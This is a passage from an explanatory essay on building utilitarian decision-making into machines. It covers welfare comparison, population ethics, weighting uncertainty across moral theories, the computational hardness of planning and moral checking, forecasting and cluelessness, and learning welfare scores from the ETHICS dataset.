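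Greaves offers a better defence. People can agree about which of two cube-shaped parcels is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side or to the volume. According to Greaves, talk of welfare before the 1940s was similar. People could agree that one life was better than another without there being any fact about how much better. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to give "welfare" a precise meaning, and the theorem is true on that meaning.

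Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers another defence of Harsanyi's conclusion, from John Broome and Mathias Risse. He accepts that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think the defence succeeds.

Greaves's defence is convincing for people who have no other way to say how much better one life is than another. A hedonist who accepts Kahneman's integral has another way, because two minutes of a given pain are twice as bad as one minute, whatever gambles the patient would take. A programmer also can't treat the dispute as merely verbal, because even if both meanings are legitimate, the council's program will build a garden under one meaning and a tennis court under the other.

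### Who goes into the sum

Harsanyi's theorem takes the list of people as given. Bentham thought the test for animals was whether they can suffer, which makes the list very long. Oesterheld's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* recommends a continuous scale of moral standing instead of a division between beings who count and beings who do not. A scale avoids a sudden jump from counting for nothing to counting fully, but it requires assigning a number to every species.

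When an action affects many creatures, even a small chance that they can feel may change the decision. Suppose Vera's care robot finds 10,000 ants in the kitchen, and getting rid of them would give her 4 units of welfare. The robot's designer thinks there is a 1% chance that ants feel anything, and that if they do, each would lose 0.1 units by dying. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10, so the robot leaves the ants alone. At a chance of 0.1%, the expected loss would be 1, and the robot would poison them. It is hard to see how anyone could defend one probability over the other.

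AI systems might also belong on the list. Burton and colleagues cite British principles of robotics that give robots no moral standing, but they think robots of the near future might be entitled to more consideration. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds could benefit far more than humans from the same resources, partly because there could be so many of them. Suppose heating Vera's flat gives her a benefit of 4. If the same electricity could run 1,000 digital minds that each gain 0.01, their total benefit would be 10, so turning off her heating would produce more total welfare. Philosophers call a being that turns resources into welfare this efficiently a "utility monster". The paper argues that most reasonable moral views face some version of the problem, because such beings could have stronger claims to state aid and scarce resources even if nobody violates anyone's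 rights.

### Total or average

The utilitarian formula doesn't discount the future, so people who will be born in 200 years count as much as Vera. What people do now also affects how many others will be born. Adding welfare and averaging it can then favor different choices, although Harsanyi points out that the two are equivalent as long as the number of people is constant.

Ten people with a welfare level of 8 have a higher average than twenty people at 5, but a lower total (80 against 100). A program whose only rule is to "produce the most happiness" could select either population.

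The total now depends on the zero. Suppose the designer decides that a life at 3 on the old scale adds no value, and subtracts 3 from every number. The smaller population then totals 10 × 5 = 50 and the larger one 20 × 2 = 40, so their ranking reverses. Any zero above 2 on the old scale has this effect. The averages become 5 and 2, in the same order as before. Comparing averages still requires the same zero for everyone, since the populations contain different people, but the order is the same wherever that zero is set.

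Averaging has odd results of its own. Adding an eleventh person at 7 to the ten at 8 lowers the average to about 7.9, so it counts as a change for the worse even if the newcomer is glad to be alive and nobody else is affected. Adding one person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing, lowers the average to about 7.2, while adding ten people at 5 lowers it to 6.5. A program that maximised the average would therefore rank creating the one miserable person above creating the ten. It would also need far more data than a program that maximised the total, because it would need data on how well everyone else's life goes, not just on what the new life adds and how it affects others.

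### The open settings

*Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) calls choices like these the "free variables" of consequentialism and argues that people's intuitions about how to set them conflict. According to *Moral divergence*, LessWrong's summary of the paper, these variables include the following.

- How much each experience is worth, on a scale from pain to pleasure.
- What counts as a preference.
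- Whether it matters that a preference is actually satisfied or only that the person experiences satisfaction.
- How to compare one person's utility function with another's.
- How to combine the results, for instance as a sum or an average.

Even with only two choices for each, there would be 32 theories that someone could reasonably call utilitarian.

Shulman and colleagues think the settings matter, even though human consequentialists who disagree about them recommend roughly similar actions. Research in moral psychology suggests that people's moral decisions come largely from unconscious intuitions, and that the theories they cite are often rationalisations. If so, human utilitarians behave alike because they share unwritten intuitions, which a machine built from the theory alone would lack.

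The agreement probably also arises because most people's options are limited, and nearly every version of utilitarianism approves of feeding the hungry and disapproves of murder. A care robot with similarly limited options might behave well under most of the 32 settings. This is less reassuring for a system that sets a country's health policy, where the choice between total and average utilitarianism could change what it does about birth rates. Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology. They doubt that philosophers will agree on one explicit theory through debate alone, and they warn that a machine trained on examples might generalise wrongly.

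### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley goes further in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018). He argues that no choice of settings is safe, because philosophers have proved that every way of ranking populations violates some strong intuition. An argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit gives the idea. Take three populations:

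- Small: ten people at 8.
- Mixed: the same ten people at 8, plus ten others at 1.
- Large: twenty people at 5.

Mixed seems no worse than Small, because the extra people have lives worth living and nobody loses anything. Large seems better than Mixed, because the same number of people have a higher total welfare (100 against 90) and share it equally. Many people also think Small is better than Large, because everyone in it is much better off. These three judgements form a circle, so no ranking can satisfy all of them. People who keep the first two and repeat the steps end up preferring an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion".

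Eckersley proposes treating such results as measures of how uncertain a machine ought to be. Suppose the machine divides its confidence among several complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least 1/3. For a circle of n judgements, this minimum is 1/n. A machine could therefore be about 67% confident in each of the three judgements, but it could not be certain of all of them. Alternatively, its ranking could be partial, leaving Small and Large unranked. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have one certain utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts him among critics of the assumption that a utility function is a good model of human preferences.

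A utilitarian can reply that rejecting any one of these comparisons breaks the circle. The total view ranks Large above Mixed above Small, so it denies that Small is better than Large. The average view ranks Small first, Large second and Mixed last, so it denies that Mixed is no worse than Small. Both views are consistent, so a utility function for populations is still possible, but the theorems show that any such function must reject at least one plausible judgment. Eckersley also needs the claim that nobody should be certain which judgment to reject. That seems right, since philosophers who know the theorems well still disagree about it.

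Another reply is that most machines never choose between populations. This protects the care robot, though not the system setting health policy.

Partial rankings also have a drawback, because they give up the completeness that made utilitarianism attractive to programmers. If Small and Large are unranked, the designer has to specify what the machine should do when it faces them. It could ask a person or do nothing, but doing nothing also has consequences. Some philosophers would accept this incompleteness because they think it is part of morality. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither better than the other nor equal. In hard choices, a tiny improvement to one option often doesn't make it better than the other, although it would if the two were exactly equal.

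### Giving weight to several theories

The obvious way to handle uncertainty is to weight each theory by its credibility. The program would choose the act with the highest value of

Σₜ cₜ × sₜ × Vₜ(a)

where Vₜ(a) is the value of act a according to theory t, cₜ is the probability that the theory is correct, and sₜ converts its numbers to a common scale.

Without the conversion, theories with bigger numbers dominate. Suppose a designer is 80% confident in the average view and 20% confident in the total view. Ten people at welfare 8 score 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 80 = 22.4, and twenty people at welfare 5 score 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24. The total view wins despite its low probability, because the two options differ by 20 in total welfare but only by 3 in average welfare. It would win with any probability above 3/23, or about 13%. If the designer instead rescaled both theories so that the options differed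 by 1 under each, the average view would win by 0.8 to 0.2. Eckersley calls this an exchange rate problem. It is the same problem as comparing Ann and Ben, but it may be harder for theories, because someone could at least compare the two neighbours' brains.

Weighting also doesn't quite do what Eckersley wanted. Once the designer has fixed all the c's and s's, the weighted sum gives every act a single number. The machine would therefore behave exactly as if it had one utility function, even though it was uncertain about which theory is true, and its verdicts would conflict with one of the three judgements about populations. It would still be better than a machine that was certain of one theory, if it changed the weights in response to good arguments.

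In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad favour a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain and vote. This avoids setting an exchange rate directly, because delegates can give way on questions that are minor under their theory in return for support on questions that are important under it. But somebody must write the rules, including how large a majority a motion needs and what happens if the delegates can't agree. Under simple majority voting without bargaining, a theory with 51% of the delegates would win every vote.

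Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that a designer who asks the public only moves the moral choices elsewhere, because somebody still has to decide who has a say, how to measure their views and how to combine them. Ann and Ben's case illustrates the last two decisions. If the council asks them only to rank the options, and gives 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, the tennis court, the garden and the workshop all score 2. If the council breaks the tie by asking how strongly each of them feels, it has to decide whether Ann's "strongly" means the same as Ben's. Ants and people who haven't been born yet can't answer the survey.

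None of these methods is hard to code. The weighted sum adds one loop to the program, and the parliament adds a voting procedure. But they need more inputs. For five theories, the designer would have to supply five probabilities and five conversion factors, and the program would have to evaluate every forecast outcome five times. One of those evaluations, for the average view, requires an estimate of how well everyone's life is going.

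## Forecasting consequences and searching the options

Most of the examples so far began with a short list of options and a forecast for each. A machine that works alone has to produce both. This can take far more time than the machine has, and no program can solve some versions of the problem, however long it runs.

### Too many plans

To separate the search from the forecasting, Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagines an oracle that gives the value of any act in a single step. A program then needs only to go through the list once, looking up each act's value and keeping the best act so far, which it returns at the end. Stenseke counts 3 + 5n steps for n acts, or 13 for two acts and 5,003 for a thousand. (The published program starts with a best value of 0, so it would return neither act in the smoke alarm case, where the scores are −3 and −9. Starting with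 the first act's score fixes this.) Looking up each person's welfare separately takes more steps, but 20 acts and 1,000 people still need only 20,000 look-ups.

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, because a faster computer doesn't change that growth rate. A method runs in "polynomial time" if its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A problem is intractable if no known method always solves it in polynomial time. Choosing from a list with an oracle is among the easiest problems by this measure.

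Searching the options becomes difficult when acts can be combined. Suppose the care robot can turn off the cooker, open a window, wake the residents and call the fire brigade. The value of doing two of these may not equal the sum of their separate values, since opening the window clears the smoke if the cooker is off but feeds the flames if a pan is still burning. The robot therefore has to consider 15 sets of acts, made up of 4 single acts, 6 pairs, 4 sets of three and 1 set of four. The order can matter too, because it is better to turn off the cooker before opening the window. Counting each order separately gives 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 plans.

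| Acts available | Sets of acts | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The number of sets is 2ⁿ − 1, which grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each extra act. The number of ordered plans grows even faster, like the factorial n × (n − 1) × … × 1. At a billion look-ups a second, a program could get through all the sets that can be made from 20 acts in about a thousandth of a second, but the ordered plans would take about 210 years. A 21st act would multiply that time by 21.

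If the values of plans followed no pattern, the robot would have to check every plan, since any plan it skipped might be the best. Real values usually have more of a pattern. If no act affects the value of any other, the robot can check each act separately and do all those that help, so four acts need only four look-ups. If ten acts fall into two groups of five that don't interact, the robot can search each group separately, with 31 look-ups per group, or 62 in total instead of 1,023. A designer could also limit plans to at most two acts, which leaves only 400 ordered plans for 20 acts, but then the robot would never find a plan that needs three. All these shortcuts depend on knowing how acts affect one another, and without an oracle the robot has to forecast that too.

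### Forecasts from causes

Utilibot's design relied on Bayesian networks for its forecasts. Stenseke's example of such a network has eight yes-or-no variables: whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether at least two train operators are at work, whether they are stressed, whether a trolley has run away, whether someone pulls a lever, whether the trolley is heading for five people, and whether it is heading for one. These can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The network stores a small table for each variable, with probabilities that depend only on the variable's direct causes, so it needs 22 numbers instead of one for every combination.

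If the causes form a simple chain, a program can work along it link by link, and the time grows in proportion to the chain's length. Calculating probabilities in networks that can have any shape is much harder. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains a 1990 proof by Cooper that encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle might be to find out whether any guest list drawn from 30 people meets a long list of conditions, such as "invite Cara or Dev or leave out Eve". The network has a coin toss for each person, a variable for each condition that is true exactly when the tosses meet it, and a last variable that is true when they meet every condition. The probability that the last variable is true is the number of guest lists that work, divided by 2³⁰. It is above zero only if at least one list works, so a fast way to calculate it would also be a fast way to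 solve the puzzle.

Nobody knows a fast way to solve all such puzzles. They belong to a class called NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" is quick to check once someone supplies a solution, such as a proposed guest list. A fast method for these puzzles would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP, so they are among the hardest in the class. Calculating probabilities in a Bayesian network is therefore "NP-hard", meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time, is smaller than NP, but the question is still open.

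Approximating the probability is no easier in general. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a probability to within a fixed margin, or to within a fixed percentage of its true value, is NP-hard. The guest list shows why allowing a percentage error doesn't make the problem easier. If no list works, the probability is exactly 0, and only 0 is within 50% of 0. If one list works, the probability is about one in a billion, and any estimate within 50% of that is above 0. Even an estimate that rough would therefore show whether any list works.

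Dagum and Luby later found a method that is guaranteed to give good estimates in polynomial time, provided that the probabilities in the network don't depend too strongly on their causes. If a smoke sensor goes off with probability 0.9 when there is smoke and 0.01 when there is none, the ratio between these is 90, which is acceptable. If the sensor never goes off without smoke, the lower probability is 0, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Huggins concludes that determinism is "the enemy". This is a problem for a household robot, because many of the facts it relies on are nearly certain. For example, a cooker that is off does not heat a pan. But some networks without the guarantee are still easy to solve, such as a chain of certain causes.

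A robot could instead learn what its acts do by trying them. This has worked very well in games such as Go, where a program can lose repeatedly without hurting anyone. But a care robot can't leave Ana and Ben asleep to learn how bad smoke injuries are. Stenseke adds that a robot with no prior knowledge of its surroundings may in the worst case need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of situations it could be in.

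Hidden information makes planning harder. The robot with the smoke sensor can't observe the fire directly, so it has to keep a probability for each situation it might be in and update these after every reading. If the number of steps has a fixed limit, a program can find the best plan, though the problem is generally intractable. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that the problem is undecidable for agents that have only probabilistic information about their situation and act over an infinite or indefinite period. This means that no program can always tell whether there is a plan that does better than a given standard, even with unlimited time and memory.

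Engineers can get around this by discounting the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the steps after the thousandth are together worth less than 1/200 of the most a single step can be worth, so a program can ignore them and still find a plan very close to the best. But utilitarianism doesn't discount, and a machine that discounted at this rate, with steps of one minute, would give almost no weight to anything that happened after tomorrow.

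### Judging a finished plan

A machine that already has a plan may still be unable to tell whether the plan is right. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, compares how hard this is under different moral principles. In their model, a situation is a list of facts, each act changes some of the facts, and a designer gives every fact and act a number.

Under their utilitarian principle, only the facts at the end matter. In one example, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. The five count +5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the one person counts +1 or −1. Pulling the lever scores 5 − 1 = 4, and leaving it alone scores 1 − 5 = −4. Pulling the lever is permissible because no situation the bystander can reach scores more than 4.

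Their duty-based principle ignores outcomes and permits a plan if none of its acts has a negative value. The lever plan passes because pulling a lever has a value of 0. When the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge, the final scores are again 4 and −4, but the plan fails because the designers gave pushing a value of −1. A program can check a plan of 50 acts by reading 50 values, and the checking time grows linearly with the plan's length.

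A plan is right under utilitarianism only if nothing else the agent could have done would have ended better, so the program has to check the alternatives as well as the plan. With 30 yes-or-no facts there are about a billion possible situations, and the program also has to find out which of them the agent can reach. Lindner and colleagues prove that this check is "PSPACE-complete", which means it is among the hardest yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE, the class of all such problems, contains everything in NP and probably much more.

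The proof turns any planning puzzle into a question about whether a very simple plan is right. For example, suppose a robot has to move boxes to get a wheelchair out of a crowded storeroom. Every fact in this puzzle is given a value of 0. The proof then adds a red button that the robot can always press and a green button that works only once the wheelchair is out. Having pressed either button is worth 1. The plan "press the red button" scores 1, which is the best possible result unless the robot can also press the green button and score 2. It can do that only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly judge one-step plans like this could therefore quickly tell whether any given planning puzzle has a solution.

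The duty check is quick only because the designers made the moral judgements when they labelled the acts, so its speed is weak evidence for the common belief that duties are easier to program. Lindner and colleagues also tested a principle based on Asimov's first law, which forbids any harm that another plan would have avoided, and checking it is PSPACE-complete as well. A milder principle forbids harm that would not have happened if the agent had left out some of its acts. To apply it, a program may have to consider every way of shortening the plan, and a plan of 20 acts has about a million. Both checks can take a lot of computation because they compare the plan with alternatives, as any principle about avoidable harm must.

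Reynolds's earlier *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005) put consequentialism and duty-based ethics in equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that both took exponential time in Reynolds's worst case. They call this result and the one from Lindner and colleagues "conflicting", and see the conflict as a sign that the subject is poorly understood. The conflict may be mostly about what following a duty involves. Reading a label is quick, but working out whether an act breaks a duty can take a long search, as the result for Asimov's law shows.

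Stenseke and Balkenius also ran an experiment with ten simulated situations, in which the acts had values between −40 and +40 that the programs had to discover. One program compared all the acts each time a situation came up. Another compared them once per situation, saved the best act as a rule and followed it from then on. Both settled on the best acts, but the second used only a twentieth of the resources. The rules were quick to follow because the program had already done the utilitarian calculation, and they stayed correct because the situations never changed.

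### What the hardness results prove

Stenseke concludes from results of this kind that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is right if a perfect machine has to find the best act quickly in every possible situation, but that is a very high standard. The results describe the worst case, the hardest problem of each size, and the proofs construct such problems using networks and plans that encode logic puzzles. Problems that arise in an ordinary setting such as a kitchen are not constructed this way, so they may be easier. Some problems are also small enough that exponential growth doesn't matter. Even a cheap computer can compare the 64 plans available to a robot with four acts.

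Some of the results also rest on unproved conjectures. If P equals NP, the milder rule against causing harm would be tractable. The utilitarian check might still be intractable, because PSPACE might be larger than P even then, though this is also unproved. The undecidability result does not depend on any such conjecture. Polynomial time also does not guarantee speed. Stenseke points out that a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable but would need about 10³⁰ steps for a problem of size 2.

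A machine that can't find the best plan might find one that is nearly as good. Stenseke asks how close the approximation must be, since the best act might be worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. Utilitarianism can answer this better than most theories because it measures the shortfall in welfare. The machine can sometimes calculate the largest possible shortfall without knowing the best plan. In the smoke alarm case, no plan can score above 0, the score for an undisturbed night without a fire. Looking in the kitchen first scores −0.03, so the robot can gain at most 0.03 by examining more plans.

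Useful limits like this are not always available. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children, where the children misbehave when nobody is watching. A robot looking after ten residents has a similar problem, because each resident's condition changes while the robot is in someone else's room. For general problems of this type, it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best schedule achieves anything, so no quick method can guarantee a good approximation unless PSPACE problems turn out to be much easier than people think. A robot might still find a good schedule for ten particular people.

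Tests of planning software suggest that many large problems are manageable. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models and conventional planners 360 new tasks, including stacking blocks, delivering goods and pushing crates around a warehouse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best conventional planner solved 234. OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5 solved none. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks, and GPT-5 produced one correct plan with 1,729 steps. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231 tasks, so it can't have been relying mainly on familiar words.

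However, any plan that reached the goal counted as a success. Gemini often solved the block tasks by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. This always works, but it can take many more moves than necessary. A utilitarian machine would have to take the extra moves into account if each one left somebody worse off. Corrêa and colleagues write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan, and that they know of no purely generative method that guarantees the shortest plan. The tasks also came with a complete description of the world, in which every act had only one possible effect, so the models had to search for a plan but hardly had to forecast.

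### Good forecasters and "what if" questions

AI has improved very quickly at forecasting too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best models are now about as accurate as superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared new models with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is reasonable.

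A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem because people and programs compete in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, but their team's lead had shrunk from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025.

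A machine that can predict events this well has much of what the smoke robot needs, since the chance of a fire tonight is an ordinary forecast. But the utilitarian formula also requires P(o | a), the probability of each outcome if the machine does a particular act. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts like this first among the things we don't yet know whether AI can do well. An example is predicting how a party's victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash, rather than just whether the party will win.

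Conditional forecasts are harder to check, because only one of the conditions comes true. If the robot wakes Ana and Ben, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had let them sleep, so the forecast for that option can't be scored. Past records can also mislead. Suppose robots called the fire brigade when there was a fire, and flats burned out on 20 of the 100 nights when they called and on 1 of the 10,000 nights when they didn't. A program that treated these figures as forecasts would never call, because calling would seem to raise the risk from 0.01% to 20%. A program can predict events very accurately from such records without knowing what its own acts would change.

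### Deciding what to leave out

No forecast can include everything. Wallach thinks the frame problem is perhaps the biggest difficulty for top-down theories, including those based on duties. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in 1969, when they were trying to describe actions in logic and had to state what each act leaves unchanged. A programmer would have to state, for instance, that opening a window doesn't repaint the walls or turn off the cooker. With 100 acts and 1,000 facts, the programmer might need nearly 100,000 such statements. Planning languages now avoid this with a convention. In Lindner and colleagues' model, for example, an act changes only the facts its description mentions, and events outside the agent's control have their own descriptions.

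The convention works only if the descriptions mention every effect that matters. Opening the window lets the smoke out, but it also lets in cold air and may let the cat out. If the robot examines every fact to decide which ones it can ignore, it has already done the work it was trying to avoid. Utilitarianism sets no limit on what the robot has to consider, because anything that affects anyone's welfare counts. If the robot ignores the cat, it is in effect predicting that the cat's escape would make little difference to the welfare of the cat or anyone else.

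Language models have probably made this easier, because they learn from text that describes a wide range of ordinary side effects. They are less reliable at keeping track of changes over a long plan. In *GAVEL* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 24.6% and 38.6% of a set of long tasks by themselves. When a separate program checked their plans against an explicit model of the world and repaired the faults, both solved nearly all the tasks. With the same help, the small model Qwen3-4B went from 2.4% to 75.2%. The checking added about 0.2 seconds to the 18 that Claude Sonnet 5 already needed.

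This is a good reason to give a moral machine an explicit model of its surroundings. But this check only shows that a plan will work, and a utilitarian also needs to know that no other plan would be better. The check also can't detect effects that the model leaves out, so a plan that lets the cat escape will pass if the model doesn't include the cat.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Utilitarians count effects a thousand years from now as fully as effects tomorrow. Critics object that we therefore can't tell which act will turn out best. Feldman, in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, describes the common response of judging acts by their expected value instead of their actual results. The utilitarian formula already uses expected value, but this helps only if the agent can estimate it.

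In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that we can foresee only a tiny part of an action's effects. A small disturbance to people's routines can change when a couple conceives, and so which child they have. That child will affect many other people and may have descendants for centuries. In Lenman's example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit's mercy had terrible results that nobody could have predicted and that far outweighed the good it did at the time.

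Suppose that waking Ana and Ben is better by 6 units in its foreseeable effects, as in the original smoke alarm case. Suppose also that the difference in unforeseeable effects follows a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of a million units. The chance that waking them turns out better in the long run is then about 50.0002%. If the right act is the one that actually has the best results, choosing by foreseeable effects is barely more reliable here than tossing a coin.

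A standard reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. For every way that waking Ana could lead to the birth of a tyrant, there is an equally likely way that letting her sleep could. If so, the expected difference is still 6, and the robot should wake her.

Lenman doubted this reply for two reasons. First, it seems to assume that possibilities are equally likely whenever we have no evidence about them, and this rule gives different answers depending on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide the effects into good and bad, the chance of bad effects is 1/2, but if we divide them into very good, slightly good and bad, it is 1/3. Second, Lenman thought that even if the unknown effects cancel, the foreseeable ones give us only a very weak reason to act when so much else is at stake. The second doubt has little force for anyone who accepts expected value, because a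 difference of 6 is worth the same however much uncertainty surrounds it. The first is a good objection to the general rule, but the robot needs only a narrow version of that rule. For each story about waking Ana there is a matching story about letting her sleep, and nothing we know makes either more likely.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts the reply for cases like this, which she calls "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, we have some reason to think the distant effects favour one act, some reason to think they favour the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. For example, giving out mosquito nets saves children from malaria, but it also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this will be good for later generations and that it will be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel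 out.

Suppose the nets do 100 units of good directly, and their effect on later generations is either +800 or −500. If p is the probability of the good effect, the expected total is 100 + 800p − 500(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 31%. If the evidence allows any p between 20% and 60%, the expected total could be anything from −140 to +380. The program had the same difficulty with the smoke sensor whose maker gave only a range of probabilities, except that an engineer could test the sensor.

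Some philosophers would have the program act on a single probability. This is easy to code and always produces an answer. But a program set to 40% would fund the nets while one set to 25% would not, and neither program's designer could show that the other was wrong.

Machines may face complex cluelessness more often than individual people do, because many copies can run the same program. When one robot wakes one couple, nobody has any reason to expect this to make the next century better or worse. But a setting that makes people in ten million homes sleep slightly less could affect accidents, work and birth rates, and there is at least some evidence about each. A designer might have every robot forecast only a week ahead. In a single flat, this loses nothing in expectation if the later effects cancel, but when the designer is choosing a setting for ten million homes, it ignores effects that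 people have some reason to expect.

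## Teaching or telling the principle to a language model

Most of the programs described so far got their welfare numbers from a user who typed them in or a designer who set a scale. Language models allow two other methods. Engineers can train a model on people's judgements about which experiences are better, so that it can score new situations. Or they can state the utilitarian principle in ordinary English and have the model work out what follows from it.

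### Learning the welfare numbers

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried the first method in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Their dataset, ETHICS, contains more than 130,000 short scenarios in five parts, one of which concerns utilitarianism. For that part, online workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) gives an example in which the narrator spends an afternoon playing hide-and-seek with a younger brother. In one version the brother giggles every time the narrator catches him, and in the other the game tires him out enough to nap without whining.

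Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model U that reads a scenario s and returns a number. Whenever workers ranked s₁ above s₂, training adjusted the model to reduce

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability that people prefer s₁. If U gives s₁ a 3 and s₂ a 1, the probability is about 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If U has them the wrong way round, the probability is 0.12 and the penalty is 2.13, so training pushes the numbers towards the right order. After enough pairs, U can score a scenario it has never seen.

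This leaves the utilitarian formula unchanged. The care robot could describe each outcome from each resident's point of view ("An alarm woke me at three and I couldn't get back to sleep"), use U to score each description, multiply each score by the outcome's probability and add the results. The principle is still top-down, but the utilities of −2 and −400 now come from examples.

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) collects the scores of several models on the utilitarianism part. Researchers selected the scenarios in the hard test so that a model can't get them right from superficial cues.

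| Model | Test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 81.6% | 73.6% |
| Delphi | 84.9% | 76.0% |

The first three are the original results. DeBERTa-v3 is a later model that Takeshita and colleagues trained. Delphi, the model of crowd morality, got the highest score with only 100 examples from the dataset. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found that a model trained to score better text above worse text did significantly better on this part than a model trained to imitate good text. The two models did about equally well on the other four parts, which ask for a yes or no instead of a ranking.

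Alizadeh and colleagues tried a method that uses no human labels. It searches for a set of answers that don't contradict one another and that the model can easily predict from each other. It got 82% of the utilitarian comparisons right with Llama-3.1-70B, but only 60% with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On everyday moral judgements, the same two small models reached 86% and 96%. These models are all well behind the current frontier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

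Utilitarianism may have been the hardest part because the two scenarios in a pair are often very similar, as in the games of hide-and-seek. Alizadeh and colleagues think it was hardest because it requires adding up consequences across people, but that can't be the explanation, since the workers ranked each scenario for only one person.

### What the learned numbers measure

The formula uses the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Suppose 90% of people prefer s₁ to s₂. The average penalty is then lowest when U(s₁) − U(s₂) = log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 99% prefer s₁, the best gap is about 4.6. The gap therefore reflects how much people agree, not how much better s₁ is. If 99% of people would rather find £20 than £10, and 99% would rather have a week without toothache than a week with it, the two pairs, each taken alone, would get the same gap.

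Comparisons with milder toothaches could widen the second gap, because people can distinguish many steps between agony and comfort. But then the unit of welfare is again Edgeworth's barely noticeable step, and a designer has to accept that every such step matters equally. ETHICS makes the problem worse by discarding scenarios on which the workers disagreed. If everybody agrees about every remaining pair, the penalty keeps falling as the numbers move further apart, so the size of the gaps depends partly on when the engineers stop training.

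Rankings of one person's experiences also can't show how to compare two people, since tripling U for every scenario about Ana would leave her ranking and Ben's unchanged. In practice the model has a single U for everyone, so it gives the same words the same number whoever they describe. This assumes that "I skipped lunch", for example, describes an equal loss for everybody, which is reasonable for two healthy adults but wrong for a diabetic, unless the description mentions the diabetes.

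Takeshita and colleagues object that a utilitarian should consider everyone an act affects, while the workers considered only the person in the scenario. The little brother's nap counts only as far as it pleases the narrator. A programmer could fix this by writing a second scenario from the brother's point of view and adding the two numbers, but would still face the problem of comparing them.

The same researchers built a working version of the weighted sum of moral theories. They trained a separate model on each of the utilitarianism, duty and virtue parts of ETHICS, then added the three models' scores with equal weight. On everyday moral judgements the combination was right 82.3% of the time, while the separate models scored between 71.5% and 77.1%. To put the theories on a common scale, they divided each theory's scores by how widely they varied across the options. This method has the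 same flaw as rescaling Ann's and Ben's welfare to run from 0 to 1, since adding a terrible option that nobody would choose can change which of the others wins.

### Utilities that models already have

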